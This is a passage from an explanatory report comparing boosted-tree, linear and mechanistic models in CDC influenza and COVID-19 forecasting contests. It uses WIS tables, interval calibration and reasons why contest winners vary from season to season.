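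Such a model can forecast a peak higher than any in the record, because its forecast turns down when too few susceptible people remain, rather than at the level where past waves turned. That could help in a record season, but no published experiment isolates this effect, and Delphi's examples offer some evidence against it. Delphi's own models and the best models from other teams predicted the downturn far too early in 2024–25. Most models' errors were about twice as large near the peak as before or after it.

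### Trees against a linear model for COVID-19

The closest thing to a controlled comparison in these contests comes from the COVID-19 hub, where the Massachusetts group submitted both a linear and a boosted model. The linear model, UMass-ar6_pooled, is an autoregression on the last six weeks of admissions after a fourth-root transform, with the same coefficients for every location. The boosted model, UMass-gbqr, shares its name with the gradient-boosted quantile regression in Flusion. The group submitted forecasts from each model in 32 of the 33 weeks.

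Delphi reports that the linear model had the second-best average WIS on the public dashboard, 37.8, behind the combined forecast's 35.2. NFIDD's evaluation also includes the boosted model. Its relative scores compare each model with the average entry, so the table divides them by the flat baseline's score to make the baseline equal 1, as in FluSight.

| Entry | Method | All places | Without the national total | All places, log scale |
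|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | Median of the entries | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| UMass-ar6_pooled | Linear autoregression | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| UMass-gbqr | Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| CEPH-Rtrend | Estimated transmission rate | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Mixture, mostly linear | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.06 |

The linear model was 8% better than the boosted one over all places, but nearly all of that gap comes from the national total. Without it, the two models tied. On the national total alone, the boosted model's average WIS was about 20% higher (worse). On the log scale, where small states count as much as large ones, the boosted model was the best individual entry among those that submitted regularly, 4% ahead of the linear one. The linear model was therefore the better choice for national forecasts, while the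 two performed similarly on state forecasts.

The boosted model was also overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained 84% of outcomes, compared with 92% for the linear model, and its 50% intervals contained 46%, compared with 58%. The main problem was forecasting too low, as NFIDD's breakdown of the average WIS shows:

| Part of the average WIS | UMass-gbqr | UMass-ar6_pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the intervals | 14.4 | 20.1 |
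| Forecast too high | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| Forecast too low | 30.4 | 16.0 |
| Total | 51.0 | 47.1 |

The boosted model gained about 11 points by having narrower intervals and overpredicting less often, but lost 14 because admissions exceeded its forecasts. These figures include the national total, which has by far the largest counts.

The short record of COVID-19 data may partly explain why the trees had no clear advantage. Delphi notes that COVID-19 has no equivalent of the older influenza data, and Shemetov and Weber count only two usable earlier seasons. Flusion's trees also did worse than a linear autoregression when they were trained on only a short record.

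The other is weak seasonality. CMU-climate_baseline, which forecasts from what happened at the same time of year in earlier seasons, had a relative WIS of 2.25, more than twice as bad as repeating the last value. In Delphi's comparison, purely seasonal forecasts scored about 4.6 times as badly as the best model for COVID-19 and about twice as badly for influenza. Flusion's trees split most often on the week of the season. If UMass-gbqr relied on that feature in the same way, it would have learned the timing of past waves that did not return on schedule. The linear model has no seasonal input, so it could not make this error. Refitting UMass-gbqr without the seasonal columns would test this explanation, but nobody appears to have done so.

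### Five contests side by side

Every contest included the combined forecast, so the table uses it as the baseline. Each value is the score of the best known entry of one kind divided by the combined forecast's score. A value below 1 means the entry did better than the combined forecast.

| Contest | Boosted trees | Linear | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza 2021–22 | No known entry | 0.90 (CMU-TimeSeries) | 1.01 (PSI-DICE) |
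| Influenza 2022–23 | No known entry | 0.87 (CMU-TimeSeries) | 0.79 (MOBS-GLEAM) |
| Influenza 2023–24 | 0.83 (Flusion) | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Influenza 2024–25 | Not first (Flusion) | 0.99 (CMU-TimeSeries) | 0.91 (PSI-PROF) |
| COVID-19 2024–25 | 1.26 (UMass-gbqr) | 1.16 (UMass-ar6_pooled) | 1.28 (CEPH-Rtrend) |

The labels are approximate, since Flusion contains a linear model and CMU-TimeSeries was a mixture by 2024–25. CEPH-Rtrend's label also depends on convention. Mathis and colleagues labelled the influenza version statistical, but a year later the CDC's rules classed as mechanistic any model with "renewal" in its description, which CEPH-Rtrend's has. The entries "above 1" in 2023–24 are known only from the CDC's log-scale scoring, and the last row uses NFIDD's scores for all places.

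Boosted trees have one clear win in this table, by Flusion, whose team had found a way to give them far more training data. The best linear entries were usually competitive, though they did not win every season. The CDC does not appear to have published a full evaluation of 2024–25 or 2025–26 like the one for 2023–24, so there is little evidence on boosted trees since Flusion's win.

Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) compared model types over ten seasons up to 2024–25 in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. From 2014 to 2020, when teams forecast doctor visits for influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the four later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, no type was consistently better. The machine-learning category also includes neural networks and other methods, so these results do not settle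 how well boosted trees perform.

The combined forecast ranked near the top in all ten seasons. Its advantage is consistency. In 2022–23, its relative WIS ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across the states, while that of individual models ranged from 0.32 to 12.35. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts* reports a similar result for RespiCast, Europe's contest. The combined forecast there beat both the last-value baseline and the individual models in most of 26 countries over two winters, although its intervals were somewhat too narrow.

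### Why the winners change

Part of the change from year to year is probably luck. Suppose 27 models are equally good, and each one's relative WIS in a given season varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner will then score about 0.2 better than average, but its expected score the next season will be average. Scoring many states and several horizons does little to average out this luck. The states share one winter, and NFIDD found that models accurate at one week were generally accurate at longer horizons too, while scores varied much more between forecast dates.

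Results also depend on the season, because a steep rise, a second peak and the absence of a wave each favour different assumptions. The organisers can't rerun a season with only one factor changed, so the explanations for MOBS-GLEAM's jump to first place, PSI-PROF's win and the weak result for trees on COVID-19 are plausible guesses. The explanation for Flusion's win is the exception, because the team refitted the model with parts of the data removed and measured the effect.

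Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in the contest tended to forecast more accurately, and the correlation was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may improve with experience, but the same pattern would appear if teams with poor models dropped out early.

### New entries since 2025

Flusion and PSI-PROF were still in the contest at the end of May 2026, according to CDC (2026). Delphi's list of influenza entries for that season also includes UMass-AR2, whose name suggests a two-lag autoregression from Flusion's team. If UMass-AR2 submits forecasts regularly, a future evaluation could compare trees with a linear model from the same team on influenza, as NFIDD's scores do for COVID-19.

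Google also entered several models, which appear to come from the work on ERA, the AI system whose test on past data Bracher and Funk criticised. The weak early result for Google_SAI-Ensemble is poor evidence about the revised version that led the real-time leaderboards in 2025–26. The name of one influenza entry, Google_SAI-FluBoostQR, suggests boosted quantile regression, so boosted trees were probably among the methods Google used. However, the whole system's leaderboard rank does not measure their contribution.

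Pretrained time-series models, such as the TimesFM model in the dengue hybrid, may also rival boosted trees on short series. But the CDC does not report them as a separate category in its evaluations, and no published study appears to have compared them with boosted trees on epidemic forecasts submitted in real time.
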